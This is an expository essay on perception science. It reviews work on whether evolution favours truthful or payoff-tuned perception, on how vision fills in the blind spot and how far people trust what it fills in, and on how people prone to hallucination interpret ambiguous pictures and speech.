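The best threshold turns out to be 100 ÷ √3, or about 58. All three territories are then red with a probability of 0.58³, or 0.195. Red territories hold 29.5 units on average and green ones 79.5, so the two-colour animal can expect

0.195 × 29.5 + 0.805 × 79.5 ≈ 69.7

units when it chooses first. An animal choosing first with perfect knowledge would get 75.5, and one choosing blindly would get 50.5. The first 3 bits therefore bring about three quarters of the possible gain, and the other 17 add fewer than 6 units. If each bit costs more than about a third of a unit, the extra detail isn't worth having.

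This animal's perceptions are coarse but not misleading, because a green territory always has more food than a red one. To test something closer to Hoffman's theory, the researchers made payoff follow a bell curve that peaked at a middling amount, 50. They compared three animals. The first saw exact amounts. The second saw three colours ordered by amount. The third saw three colours ordered by payoff, so a very small and a very large amount could look the same. This third kind of perception is payoff-tuned, meaning that it sorts states of the world by their benefit to the perceiver.

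When information carried no penalty, the animal with exact perception did best. Its payoff against a payoff-tuned opponent averaged 64.5, compared with 61.8 for another payoff-tuned animal and 59.1 for the animal with ordered colours. Once the penalty for the exact perceiver exceeded about 4.3% of its average payoff, the payoff-tuned animals drove both of the others to extinction. This threshold fell to 2.8% with 30 territories and to 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory.

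Hoffman later wrote of true perceptions that natural selection "generally drives them to extinction". Mark and colleagues had said only that selection *can* do this, and their results support only that weaker claim. A simulated animal limited to three colours does better if it matches them to payoff than to quantity, but whether it can use more colours depends on the penalty for gathering information, which the researchers chose and did not measure in real animals.

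### Fitness beats truth, one task at a time

Simulations cover only the cases that someone has run, so Hoffman's group also looked for a proof. Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and others published the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem in 2021. It compares two ways of acting on an ambiguous percept. The "truth" strategy is to pick the most probable state of the world and act as if it were certain. The "fitness" strategy is to average the payoff over all the states that could have produced the percept. According to the theorem, the fitness strategy usually wins, and its advantage grows with the number of percepts available.

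Suppose that, judging by its appearance, a mushroom has a 60% chance of being nourishing, with a payoff of 10, and a 40% chance of being worthless. A nearby root has a certain payoff of 8. The truth strategy treats the mushroom as nourishing and picks it. The fitness strategy values the mushroom at 0.6 × 10 = 6 and picks the root, which is the better choice.

But the truth strategy lost here because it ignored the 40% possibility. An animal that assigned accurate probabilities to both possibilities would also value the mushroom at 6. The theorem is therefore good evidence against acting on a single best guess, but much weaker evidence against representing the world accurately.

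The theorem has two other important assumptions. One is that the animal has a single payoff function, which amounts to having one task. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* explains that this favours payoff tuning because the animal can merge all states with equal payoffs and save its limited set of percepts for differences that matter to that task. The other assumption is that all possible payoff functions count. A related result from the same group, that payoffs almost never preserve the order of the quantities they depend on, also assumes this. If 11 quantities all have different payoffs, there are 39,916,800 ways to rank them, and payoff rises steadily with quantity in only one.

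In nature, similar quantities usually have similar payoffs, so a match between payoff and quantity is not the remarkable coincidence it would be if every ranking were equally likely. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, point out that without this pattern an animal would have no use for perceiving the quantity. They were more interested in the assumption that the animal has only one task.

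### A second use for the same perception

Berke and colleagues give an example of a resource whose quantities, from 1 to 11, have these payoffs:

0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0

An animal that sees only two colours could have colours that track payoff or colours that track quantity. If quantities from 4 to 8 look green and the rest look red, green things have an average payoff of 88 ÷ 5 = 17.6 and red things 24 ÷ 6 = 4. If colour instead tracks quantity, with 1 to 5 looking red and 6 to 11 looking green, the averages are 9.2 for red and 11 for green. Colour is an excellent guide to what to pick in the first case but hardly helps in the second.

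Payoff-tuned organisms can see some of the truth, so Hoffman goes too far when he describes them as seeing none of it. Both of these animals can narrow 11 possibilities down to five or six, so they get the same amount of information about quantity. If the payoff-tuned animal sees green, the quantity is between 4 and 8. But its colours don't preserve the order of the quantities, because red covers both 1 and 11.

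Suppose the animal has a second task in which less is better, with a payoff of 11 minus the quantity. This task is only an illustration. Berke and colleagues excluded from their simulations any payoff that steadily rises or falls with quantity, because payoff-tuned and truthful perception would then coincide. The table shows the average payoff for each colour group.

| How the colours divide the quantities | Middling is best | Less is better |
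|---|---|---|
| 4–8 against the rest | 17.6 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| 1–5 against 6–11 | 9.2 and 11 | 8 and 2.5 |

On the second task, the payoff-tuned colours are useless, since both groups average 5. The ordered colours now work well.

That alone does not make the ordered colours better overall. Suppose the animal can always find something of the better colour, and the two tasks come up equally often. The payoff-tuned colours then average (17.6 + 5) ÷ 2 = 11.3, and the ordered colours average (11 + 8) ÷ 2 = 9.5. The ordered colours would have the higher average only if the second task made up more than about 69% of the animal's choices. The result depends heavily on how many tasks there are and how much they differ.

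### From one task to two thousand

Hoffman and Manish Singh had themselves asked in 2012 whether having more tasks to perform would make perception more truthful. They saw no reason in principle why it should, but left the question open until someone had modelled it in detail.

Berke and colleagues did so by simulation, starting each run with 1,000 animals that saw each of 11 resource quantities as red or green at random. In every generation, each animal made 100 choices, each from a set of 2 to 11 resources. It knew which task it faced and chose the colour with the higher average payoff for that task, but it could not change which quantities looked red or green. Animals that gathered more left more offspring, and each of the 11 colour assignments had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in each offspring. Each run lasted 1,500 generations, and the researchers did 1,000 runs for each number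 of tasks.

A perception counted as truthful if one colour covered all the lower quantities and the other all the higher ones. With a single task, truthful perception became the most common kind in only 8% of simulations, often because the payoffs happened to be higher near one end. That share rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half by 200, and 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of the surviving animals divided the quantities as evenly as possible, five on one side and six on the other.

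Truthful perception started these contests at a disadvantage. Only about 1% of the possible colour assignments are truthful, so very few of the first animals had a truthful assignment, and mutations were much more likely to produce untruthful ones.

A second set of simulations, in which the animals had only two tasks, shows that the variety of the tasks matters as well as their number. When the two payoff curves were almost identical, 90% of simulations ended with perceptions that were not truthful. When the curves overlapped by about half, 91% ended with truthful perceptions, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all of them did. The curves were generally broader than in the first set, so overlap alone may not explain why two tasks were enough to produce truthful perceptions when five were not in the first set.

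These results depend on the animal being unable to change its perception to suit its goal. If an apple could look one way to a hungry person and another way to someone who needed something to throw, each appearance could be tuned to a single payoff. Berke and colleagues doubt that human vision works like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Some experiments had suggested that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect vanished when researchers gave participants another explanation for the backpack. The issue is still controversial, and Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on perception being inflexible.

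Their simulations support a more modest claim than their conclusion that people perceive the world "as it is, after all". An animal that sees 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green has the order of the quantities right, but it can't tell 6 from 11.

### Which distinctions must an animal keep?

A theorem from 2026 shows more exactly what many tasks require. Dalla Riva considers an animal with a fixed encoding, which assigns every state of the world to a percept. For each task, the animal estimates the payoff from the percept alone. The difference that the animal's tasks make between two states, *a* and *b*, is

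D(a, b) = average over tasks of (payoff of a − payoff of b)²

where commoner tasks count for more. If D is zero, the two states have the same payoff on every task that matters, and the animal loses nothing by perceiving them as the same. If D is above zero, merging them causes errors, because on some task the animal must make a single estimate for two different payoffs. The theorem says that an encoding is free of error exactly when it never merges two states whose D is above zero.

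In the earlier example, quantities 2 and 10 both have a payoff of 2 on the first task, so D is zero for that task alone. On the second task their payoffs are 9 and 1. If the two tasks are equally common, D is (0² + 8²) ÷ 2 = 32. An animal that perceives 2 and 10 as the same can do no better on the second task than estimate a payoff of 5 for both, which is wrong by 4 each time. The first task has only six different payoffs, so six percepts are enough for the 11 quantities, but an animal that does both tasks needs 11 percepts.

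Adding tasks can never reduce the number of distinctions an animal needs. If an animal has too few percepts for them all, its best encoding merges the states whose confusion reduces its payoff least. Dalla Riva's example is a bird of prey that sees moving things in fine detail by giving up detail in the textures of still ones. An animal can keep or lose a distinction that none of its tasks requires without affecting its success.

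The theorem identifies the best encoding, but evolution may not reach it. Dalla Riva simulated animals that had 11 percepts for representing 11 quantities, using six families of tasks. In the family that separated the quantities most clearly, about 63% of the animals ended up with a different percept for every quantity. That share was about 17% in the next best family and close to zero in the other four. In those four, some pairs of quantities differed so little in payoff that selection could not stop mutations from giving both the same percept.

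Dalla Riva thinks this settles the dispute, with Hoffman right about the distinctions no task needs and Berke and colleagues right about the rest. But the theorem uses a weaker idea of truth than their simulations do. It requires only that different states produce different percepts, however those percepts relate to each other. An animal that saw the 11 quantities as 11 colours in a jumbled order would meet this requirement, and so would a desktop with a separate icon for every file. The theorem therefore gives good reason to think that perceptions track useful differences in the world, but not that they resemble it.

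### Too much salt or too little

The vision scientist Barton Anderson, whose work Dalla Riva draws on, raised another objection to the idea that perception tracks payoff. Animals need a moderate amount of salt. If a shortage and an excess had the same payoff and therefore felt the same, an animal could tell that something was wrong but not whether to seek salt or avoid it. To correct the imbalance within its lifetime, it has to perceive whether it has too little salt or too much.

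Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *Probing the interface theory of perception*, reply that the time scale on which animals adapt is irrelevant to whether perception tracks utility. This is partly right, because finding salt when it is short also has a payoff, and selection could tune perception to that payoff too. But perception tuned this way would have to distinguish a shortage from an excess, which is what Anderson wanted. In Dalla Riva's terms, correcting an imbalance is a further task, which requires distinguishing states that the original payoff did not separate.

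The philosopher Manolo Martínez builds a similar case around bark beetles, some of which need both a tree's smell and the colour of its bark to judge it. *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* first reproduces a result like Hoffman's. When a middling value of a single cue is best, four signals tuned to payoff give an average payoff of 0.67, compared with 0.48 for four signals that follow the order of the cue. Martínez then adds a second context. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best strength of smell is 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark. A beetle whose signals follow the strength of the smell can go for the lowest signal on dark bark and the highest on light, and it averages 0.66. Signals tuned to both payoff curves at once average only 0.44.

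The comparison in Martínez's model is not quite even, because the beetle with ordered signals changes its preference with the bark, while the payoff-tuned beetle always prefers the same signal. Some of the gap may therefore come from flexible behaviour rather than truthful perception. Berke and colleagues let all their animals adjust their choices to the task, and truthful perception still won when the tasks were varied enough. Martínez also finds that payoff tuning wins again when the two best strengths are close together.

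Hoffman's collaborators Singh and Prakash have a reply that applies to all of these models. In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, they agree that organisms have many payoff functions, but suggest that an animal might evolve a compromise: several representations, each serving a group of similar tasks and none tuned to the truth. Berke and colleagues accept the logic, and say that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could have one dimension tuned to each task. They also suggest that the interface theory may fit a dung beetle, which has few goals. Human vision seems a much less promising case. Someone looking at a branch may want a weapon, a walking stick, a splint or firewood, and often wants something that none of their ancestors needed.

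Singh and Prakash add that our perceptions are broadly useful because they are tuned to many payoffs, not to truth. This looks like a false choice given Dalla Riva's theorem, because a fixed perception that is well tuned to enough different payoffs must preserve whichever differences between states those payoffs depend on.

They also go far beyond the simulations in claiming that shape, position and time are the wrong terms for describing reality, and that neurons cause none of our behaviour. Simulated foraging can hardly support these claims, because these models all assume that there are real quantities of food and real animals that eat, breed and die. Thompson objected to Seth's "controlled hallucination" on similar grounds.

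### Can a hallucination be useful by definition?

If no perception is true, falsehood can't distinguish an illusion from ordinary sight. Hoffman therefore redefines both illusions and hallucinations as perceptions that are not adaptive guides to behaviour. He calls such a perception an illusion if most people have it in a certain context, and a hallucination if few people have it and it occurs without an appropriate context.

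Under Hoffman's definition, hallucinations cannot be useful, at least if "useful" means guiding behaviour adaptively. Suppose a man alone at home hears a voice telling him to see a doctor, and the doctor finds a tumour in time to treat it. Under the standard definition, he had a hallucination that helped him. Under Hoffman's, it may not have been a hallucination, depending on whether "adaptive" applies to this one occasion or to hearing voices in general, which the definition leaves unclear.

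Only the label has changed in the man's case. People would still want to know how often experiences with no matching object help those who have them, but they would need a new word for those experiences.

Hoffman's definition of illusion also fits harmless errors poorly. In neon colour spreading, a green glow seems to fill the gaps between short green lines when black lines extend the green ones. Hoffman calls this an illusion because seeing a coloured surface there is not adaptive. But the glow does not harm the viewer, and the obvious reason to call it an illusion is that there is no green ink in the gaps. The standard definitions fit such cases better, and with them researchers can find out whether a false perception helps.

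### Dragonflies on oil

Hoffman's definitions do draw attention to the important fact that the same perception can be a good guide in one place and a disastrous one in another. Many dragonflies lay their eggs in water, and for millions of years they have found it by a visual shortcut. Light reflected from water is partly polarised, meaning its waves vibrate more in one direction than in others, and dragonflies seek out surfaces that polarise light strongly.

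Crude oil and asphalt polarise light more strongly than water does. Hoffman, citing experiments by Horváth and colleagues, reports that dragonflies find pools of oil more attractive than water and die there in large numbers. Asphalt roads attract them too. Biologists call such places ecological traps.

Hoffman takes the case to show that dragonflies evolved a shortcut instead of a true perception of water, but it need not show that their perception is false. A dragonfly over an oil pool may detect polarised light accurately and then mistakenly treat whatever polarises light as a place to lay eggs. Polarised light had reliably led dragonflies to water for millions of years because little else around them polarised light so strongly, but at the oil pool it no longer indicated water.

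The psychologist John Hummel imagined a world in which the best quantity of a resource is 50 today and 75 tomorrow, and predicted that truthful animals would beat payoff-tuned ones. Singh and Prakash answer that payoff-tuned strategies might adapt just as quickly. That depends on whether the animal needs new preferences or new perceptions. Suppose the best quantity in the earlier example moves from 6 to 11. An animal with the ordered colours can keep choosing green, which covers 6 to 11. The payoff-tuned animal sees both 11 and 1 as red, so switching its preference to red won't help it tell the best quantity from one of the worst. It needs new perceptions, and if those are inherited, it won't get them in its lifetime.

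The dragonfly's problem is harder still because oil attracts it more strongly than water does. Preferring weaker polarisation might keep it away from oil, but could also lead it away from good ponds. A second cue that differs between oil and water, such as smell, would help more if the dragonfly checked it before landing.

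## The blind spot: how vision fills a gap and how far people trust the result

Each eye has a blind spot, a small area that sends no signal to the brain. The brain fills the gap based on the surroundings, which usually match what is there. Experimenters can work out exactly which part of a scene a person is not sensing, so the blind spot is a good place to study how far people trust what their own vision has added.

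The blind spot exists because the nerve fibres of the vertebrate retina lie in front of the light receptors and must pass back through the retina to reach the brain. They leave together at the optic disc, which has no receptors. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres run behind its receptors. Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, found that their subjects' blind spots were just under 5° wide and lay nearly 16° from the point the eye was looking at, on the side nearer the temple. On a screen 60 centimetres away, a gap that size would hide a disc about 5 centimetres across.

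Someone who closes their left eye, looks steadily at a mark on a table and slides a coin to the right will find a place where the coin vanishes and they see more table instead.

### How vision covers the gap

Colours, textures and moving patterns can all spread across the blind spot immediately. How this happens is less clear. Weil and Rees (2011), in *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, describe a theory that the visual system ignores the missing input and labels the region "more of the same", without constructing anything to fill the gap. The rival theory is that cells which map the region become active, point by point, much as they would if light had fallen there.

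Studies of monkeys and people have produced different results on whether the primary visual cortex helps fill in the blind spot. *Precise visuotopic organization of the blind spot representation in primate V1* (Azzi, Gattass and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from capuchin monkeys in which a long moving bar could trigger activity in the part of this area that corresponds to the blind spot. *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot* reports that human brain scans showed no response in the same part, although none of the participants reported that the bar split in two as it crossed the gap. In people, the brain may fill the gap at a later stage of processing.

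Revina and Maus (2020), in *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot*, measured filling-in without asking people whether they experienced it. Participants saw two vertical bars of moving stripes, one after the other, and said which had more stripes. One bar was always intact, with 0.30 stripes per degree of visual angle. The other sometimes ran through the blind spot. If people saw no stripes in the gap, it would need about 0.49 stripes per degree to seem to have as many stripes as the intact bar. In the larger group of participants, it needed only 0.33, so they were evidently counting stripes that their eyes had not picked up.

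The researchers also made artificial gaps of the same size in the same part of the other eye's view. A bar with a grey patch over its middle needed 0.39 stripes per degree, and a bar with its middle erased needed about 0.38. People therefore added some stripes to these gaps too, but fewer than at the blind spot. Revina and Maus suggest that filling-in is weaker when the visual system has evidence that there is a gap.

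With no signal from the gap, the estimate rests entirely on the prior that the surroundings continue across it, which is usually true of walls, lawns and pages of print over another 5°. When the prior is wrong, the error normally doesn't last long. The left eye's blind spot is left of centre and the right eye's is right of centre, so each eye sees what the other misses, and a person with one eye can see the hidden region by looking somewhere else. The error would last only if someone used a single eye and kept it still while an object small enough to fit inside the gap stayed there.

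### Choosing the patch that could hide a break

Ehinger and colleagues gave their subjects shutter glasses, which let a screen show a separate picture to each eye. The subjects looked at a central mark with a round striped patch, 9.6° wide, on either side. The stripes in each patch either continued all the way across or were broken by an inset, 2.4° wide, with stripes at right angles to the rest. If a patch was centred on the blind spot, the blind spot hid any inset but not the outer stripes, so the patch looked continuous either way.

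A patch on the left could go to the left eye, where it fell on the blind spot, or to the right eye, where it fell on working retina at the same distance from the centre. Subjects saw it in the same place either way. The 24 subjects had to say which of the two patches was continuous.

When one patch had a visible inset, people chose the other in 98.8% of trials. When both patches were in blind spots, a hidden inset made no difference to their choices, which confirms that they could not see it. In other trials, one patch was in a blind spot and one was outside, and both looked continuous. The patch outside had to be continuous, because the subject could see all of it, but the one in the blind spot sometimes contained an inset. Putting a patch in the blind spot nevertheless raised the chance of its being chosen by 15 percentage points (95% credible interval 8.5 to 21.1), for example from 50%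 to about 65%. Ehinger and colleagues had expected people either to have no preference or to favour the patch they could see in full.

Because this result was surprising, two further experiments repeated it. They also tested whether people simply prefer patches in the outer half of each eye's view, where the blind spot lies and where people are somewhat better at judging things like brightness and orientation. In the second experiment, with 27 new subjects, the preference was 12.5 points at the blind spot and 6.6 points at a position above it, also in the outer half. In the third, with 24 people, it was 13.2 points at the blind spot, 2.9 on the side nearer the centre and 4.8 on the far side. So there is a general preference for the outer half, but it is too small to account for the result.

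When Ehinger and colleagues asked a fourth group of 25 people to pick the patch *with* the inset, the preference reversed. This group favoured the fully visible patch by 7.7 points, so people weren't simply choosing whatever was in the blind spot. Their preference was again the opposite of what it should have been, since only the filled-in patch could be hiding an inset.

A subtler possibility is probability matching, in which people guess each outcome in proportion to how often they have seen it. Because nobody ever sees an inset in the blind spot, subjects might learn from the clear trials that patches there always look continuous, and guess accordingly when unsure. In the last experiment, the researchers therefore stopped showing insets in the outer position above the blind spot as well, so that subjects saw only continuous patches in both positions. If people were matching probabilities,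 the two preferences should have been equal, but they were 14.5 points at the blind spot and 5.8 above it.

Across the four experiments that used the original task, the preference was 13.8 points, of which 9.4 were specific to the blind spot. The evidence has some weaknesses. Only 100 of the 175 participants were included in the analysis, and 56 of the others had failed a screening test, mostly, it seems, because they were inattentive or had trouble seeing the patches. In the second experiment, the first 18 subjects did not show a clear difference between the blind spot and the position above it, and the researchers then added nine more. That comparison would be weak evidence by itself, but the third and fifth experiments found similar differences.

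No one knows why people would prefer the filled-in patch. Ehinger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the retina around the blind spot may send an unusually strong signal, which filling-in then spreads across the gap. They also speculate that a predicted pattern may seem cleaner than a sensed one because no input conflicts with it.

People usually give less weight to a noisy signal, as when they combine sight and touch to judge an object's size, so they should have given less weight to the filled-in patch. But these subjects only chose between patches, and nobody asked how sure they were, so "more real than veridical" is an interpretation of their choices. Later experimenters set out to measure confidence separately.

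### The blind centre of night vision

The middle of the retina has no rods, the receptors that work in very dim light, so at night everyone has a second gap where they are looking. Gloriani and Schütz (2019), in *Humans Trust Central Vision More Than Peripheral Vision Even in the Dark*, used striped discs with centres small enough to fit inside this gap. They showed people a continuous disc and a broken one, one after the other, in dim light. People could hardly tell which was which when the discs appeared at the centre of gaze (56.6% correct), but were right 94.9% of the time when the discs appeared 4° to the side.

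The researchers then put a broken disc at the centre and a continuous one to the side, where people could see it properly. The observers still identified the central disc as the continuous one in 64% of trials when the other disc was at 4° and 68% when it was at 8°. In a second experiment, nine people first chose which disc they wanted to judge. When a broken disc was at the centre and the other was 8° away, they chose the central one 79% of the time. The broken discs they chose at the centre looked continuous in 90% of cases.

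However, people also preferred the central disc in daylight, when they could see it. Central vision is sharper by day, so it makes sense to favour it then, and people may keep the habit after dark. If so, they trust the centre of gaze rather than filling-in itself. That habit cannot explain the result at the blind spot, where both patches were equally far from the centre.

In *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision*, Men and Schütz (2026) measured accuracy and confidence separately. Their 18 participants judged whether each of two discs was continuous or broken, then said which judgment they were more confident about. When stimuli reached only the rods, accuracy was 54% at the centre of vision and 92% to the side. Yet when the disc at the side was continuous and the central one was broken, people were more confident about the central one roughly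 62% of the time. When the disc at the side was visibly broken, they had no clear preference, although their judgments at the side were far more accurate.

The same thing happened at twilight brightness, when a special projector stimulated the rods but left the cones, the daylight receptors, almost unaffected. Men and Schütz caution that ordinary twilight stimulates both, so people may not show this overconfidence on an evening walk.

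### Covered lines and interrupted tones

An object partly hidden behind another also has a gap, but the viewer can see what causes it. In *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026) tested four kinds of line: a complete line, a line with a piece missing from the middle, a line with its middle covered by a white disc, and an illusory line that seemed to lie across two black discs, although nothing marked its edges between them.

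In the experiment most like those on the blind spot, 55 people judged whether the middle of a line continued or turned at right angles. The line was complete, partly covered, illusory, or broken by an open gap. People were right about complete lines 99% of the time and could only guess about the other three types. Their guesses show that they were completing the lines, because they reported a turned middle in 66% of trials with an open gap but in only 34% with a covered line and 18% with an illusory one. When they chose which of two judgments they were more confident in, they picked their judgment of the complete line over that of any other type about nine times in ten, and had no preference among the other three.

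The nine-in-ten figure is probably inflated, because the researchers kept only participants who had chosen the complete line in more than 68% of such comparisons. This removed the people who might have trusted the completed lines. The two earlier experiments did not select people this way. In one, 46 participants judged which way a line was tilted, and they were about as accurate with a covered line as with a complete one, but slightly less confident. In the other, 37 participants judged whether two halves of a line were aligned, and confidence was much lower for all three kinds of incomplete line. Both results held when the researchers added the excluded participants back.

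With sounds, the same team found nearly the opposite. In *Confidence in auditory perceptual completion* (Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz, 2025), listeners heard a steady tone with a burst of noise in the middle. The tone either continued through the noise or stopped during it. People could easily tell which had happened if the noise was much higher in pitch than the tone. But if the noise covered the same range of pitch, they usually heard the tone continue even when it had stopped, and they correctly identified interrupted tones only 13.3% of the time.

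Twenty listeners then compared their confidence in pairs of judgments. When masking noise accompanied both a continuous and an interrupted tone, they were more confident about the continuous one 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When only the interrupted tone was masked, they were more confident about the continuous one 60.3% of the time. If they had discounted every masked tone, that figure would have been close to 100%. They had heard labelled examples of each kind beforehand, so they had some warning that an interrupted tone could sound continuous.

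### Does noticing the gap make the difference?

Baykan and colleagues propose that people trust a completion less when they are aware that information is missing. The proposal fits three of the cases well. People don't notice the blind spot or the rodless centre of the eye, and they trust what they see there. When a disc covers a line, they can see the disc, and they are less confident in the completion.

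The explanation fits the tones less well, because listeners could hear the noise. Baykan and colleagues reply that hearing a noise is different from realising that it has masked something. They may be right, but this makes the explanation harder to test. If any confident listener counts as unaware of the missing information, no result with sounds could contradict the explanation.

An experiment with hidden objects is a more serious difficulty. In *Underestimation of the number of hidden objects* (Men, Altin and Schütz, 2023), 44 people saw pairs of game boards, some partly covered by a green mesh, and judged which board had more pieces. Afterwards, 86% said they had sometimes had the impression that the mesh covered part of a board, and 95% said that pieces could have been behind it. Yet they were as confident about covered boards as about open ones. In a follow-up with a larger cover and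 ten pieces in view, people estimated on average that about two more were hidden, when there should have been about ten.

Another explanation is that people base their confidence on how consistently they give the same answer, whether or not it is right. Someone who hears every masked tone as continuous would then feel sure each time. In the experiments with tones, consistency predicted confidence better than accuracy did. A statistical model that included consistency explained 50% of the variation in confidence ratings, compared with 24% for the same model with accuracy in its place. People were also less consistent about incomplete lines than about complete ones.

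In the experiments on tilt and alignment, people were less confident about covered lines even after the researchers accounted for how consistent the answers were. So a visible cover seems to reduce confidence for some reason other than consistency. People could be less confident because they are aware of the gap, but it could also be because they see less of the line, since a plain gap reduced confidence about as much.

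An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people a filled-in patch and a visibly covered one of the same size, at the same place in the eye, and asking how sure they were of each. Revina and Maus had nearly the right displays, but they asked only about the number of stripes. For now, it seems that noticing a gap can lower confidence in a completed percept but does not reliably do so.

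### Useful on average, unmarked in the single case

Filling-in is reliable in ordinary surroundings. A person who believes that the lawn continues across their blind spot will nearly always be right, and a reliabilist would call that belief justified. Filling-in is much less reliable in a laboratory where an experimenter puts breaks in a pattern at exactly that spot, though it feels no different to the viewer.

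People's confidence could be well calibrated overall and still not help them tell what they sensed from what they filled in. Suppose that what they see in the blind spot is right 98% of the time, that what they see just outside it is always right, and that they are 99% confident of both. Over equal numbers of each, their confidence matches their accuracy, even though they are slightly overconfident about what they filled in and slightly underconfident about what they sensed. The masked tones come close to this, since listeners were about equally confident whether or not the tone had really continued. The blind spot is slightly worse, because people favour the patch whose middle they filled in, which deserves less trust. Since their choices depend on whether they sensed the middle of a patch, some information about the difference must reach the decision.

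They could still protect themselves by checking, which for the blind spot takes only a glance. Baykan and Schütz (2025), in *Eye movements do not preferentially test inferences in the blind spot*, tested whether people do this. Thirty-one participants searched two patches of visual noise, one on each side, for a small tilted target. They were told to look towards it and then report its tilt. Sometimes only one eye received the picture, and the target lay in that eye's blind spot. If people thought the blind spot might be hiding something, they should have looked there when they saw no target on the other side.

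Participants looked to the correct side exactly half the time. The eye that received the picture changed unpredictably, so there was no fixed side to check. They got the tilt right in 96% of trials when they looked to the correct side and in 59%, not much better than guessing, when they looked the other way. In a second experiment, the researchers showed the picture to the same eye for a whole block of trials, so targets always disappeared on the same side, and participants learned to look there first.

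## People prone to hallucination and the reading of ambiguous pictures and speech

Everyone's visual system fills in the blind spot, but only some people hallucinate. One theory is that their brains rely on expectations, as everyone's do, but give them too much weight relative to the senses. If so, they might do better than others when the senses supply little information and the expectation is correct. Psychologists have tested this with blotchy pictures and distorted speech, and have found an advantage on some tasks, none on others, and a disadvantage on a few.

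### Strong expectations or weak senses

*Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes two ways the brain could go wrong in weighing prior expectations against sensory signals in someone who hears voices. It could be too sure that a voice is present, or it could give too little weight to the silence that contradicts it. Either error would make the person hear a voice in silence, so evidence that someone relies heavily on expectation does not show which has occurred. Researchers call the general idea the strong-prior account.

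Relying on expectation can help people interpret an ambiguous sight correctly. *Making Sense of an Ambiguous World*, from Neuroscience News, gives the example of someone who glimpses a fast black shape disappearing behind the sofa in their own living room and sees the family cat, which it probably is.

### Blotches that turn into a person

A photograph reduced to black and white, with no greys, can look like meaningless blotches. Once people have seen the original, they can usually find the figure in the blotches.

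In *Shift toward prior knowledge confers a perceptual advantage in early psychosis*, Teufel, Subramaniam and colleagues (2015) measured how much prior knowledge helps people interpret two-tone pictures. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations and delusions. The researchers tested 18 unmedicated people with very early signs of it, whose symptoms fell short of a diagnosis, and 16 healthy volunteers. Everyone judged whether each two-tone picture contained a person, looked at colour photographs that included the originals, and then judged the two-tone pictures again. Both groups improved, but the people with early signs of psychosis improved more.

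In a second study, 40 healthy people did the same task and filled in questionnaires about odd perceptions and beliefs. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* (Alderson-Day, Moffatt and colleagues, 2022) reports that improvement correlated at 0.42 with hallucination-like experiences and at 0.33 with delusional ideas. Scores for hallucination-like experiences therefore account for about 18% of the variation in improvement. With only 40 people, the true value of the 0.42 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65.

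Patients often do worse than healthy people on laboratory tests for reasons such as poor concentration. A strength of this design is that such reasons cannot explain why the patients gained more here. But the photographs gave everyone true information about the pictures they were judging. Teufel and colleagues warn that in most natural viewing, the same shift towards prior knowledge may cause people to perceive things wrongly.

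Davies, Teufel and Fletcher (2017), three members of the Cambridge and Cardiff group, later looked for such a disadvantage in *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs Are Associated With Shifts Toward Different Types*. They suspected that hallucination-prone people accept a looser match between what they expect and what they see, and so would get the gist of a picture easily but get its details wrong. They put a small dot on each two-tone picture and asked 38 healthy people whether it lay on the hidden figure. In some trials the dot was far from the figure's edge, so a rough impression was enough. In others it was just inside or outside an edge that was visible only in the original photograph.

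People who scored higher on hallucination-proneness gained more from the photograph when they needed only the gist and, contrary to expectation, were no worse at the details. When delusion-proneness was held constant, they were much better at the details too, while delusion-prone people were much worse. This opposite pattern for details remained significant after correction for 36 comparisons, but the simple advantage for gist did not. The two traits were also correlated at 0.67, and a sample of 38 people is small for separating their effects.

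### Sentences hidden in whistles

Sine-wave speech replaces the main frequencies of a voice with a few gliding tones. Most people who hear it without being told what it is think of birdsong or aliens, but many can understand it once they know it is speech.

Perhaps 1–2% of the population hear frequent, complex voices. *Distinct processing of ambiguous speech in people with non-clinical auditory verbal hallucinations* (Alderson-Day, Lima and colleagues, 2017) compared 12 people who regularly heard voices, but had never received a psychiatric diagnosis because of them, with 17 people who did not hear voices. Everyone lay in a brain scanner for 20 minutes and listened for a target sound that was noisier than the rest. The researchers did not mention speech, but 45 of the 108 sounds contained a hidden sentence, such as "The clown had a funny face".

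Afterwards, nine of the 12 voice-hearers said they had noticed words, compared with eight of the 17 others. In groups this small, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in four. The difference in timing is better evidence. On a scale of six blocks, voice-hearers reported noticing words at 3.71 on average and the others at 4.94, about four minutes later. Those who had heard more voices in the past week also tended to notice earlier. After the researchers revealed the hidden speech and trained everyone to understand it, the two groups performed equally well.

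Participants reported these times from memory, and someone inclined to hear speech in anything might name an early one. The brain scans count somewhat against that explanation. Even before the reveal, a brain region involved in attention distinguished sounds containing a sentence from similar sounds without one more strongly in voice-hearers than in the others. A habit of hearing speech everywhere would not obviously produce that result.

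In a 2022 paper, Alderson-Day and colleagues reported a better test. They played another kind of disguised speech to 134 healthy people, again without warning, and then tested their memory for the hidden words. People more prone to hearing voices were more likely to have noticed the speech, and they remembered more of the words. They could not have identified the words just by guessing that speech was present, so this is good evidence of a real but limited perceptual advantage.

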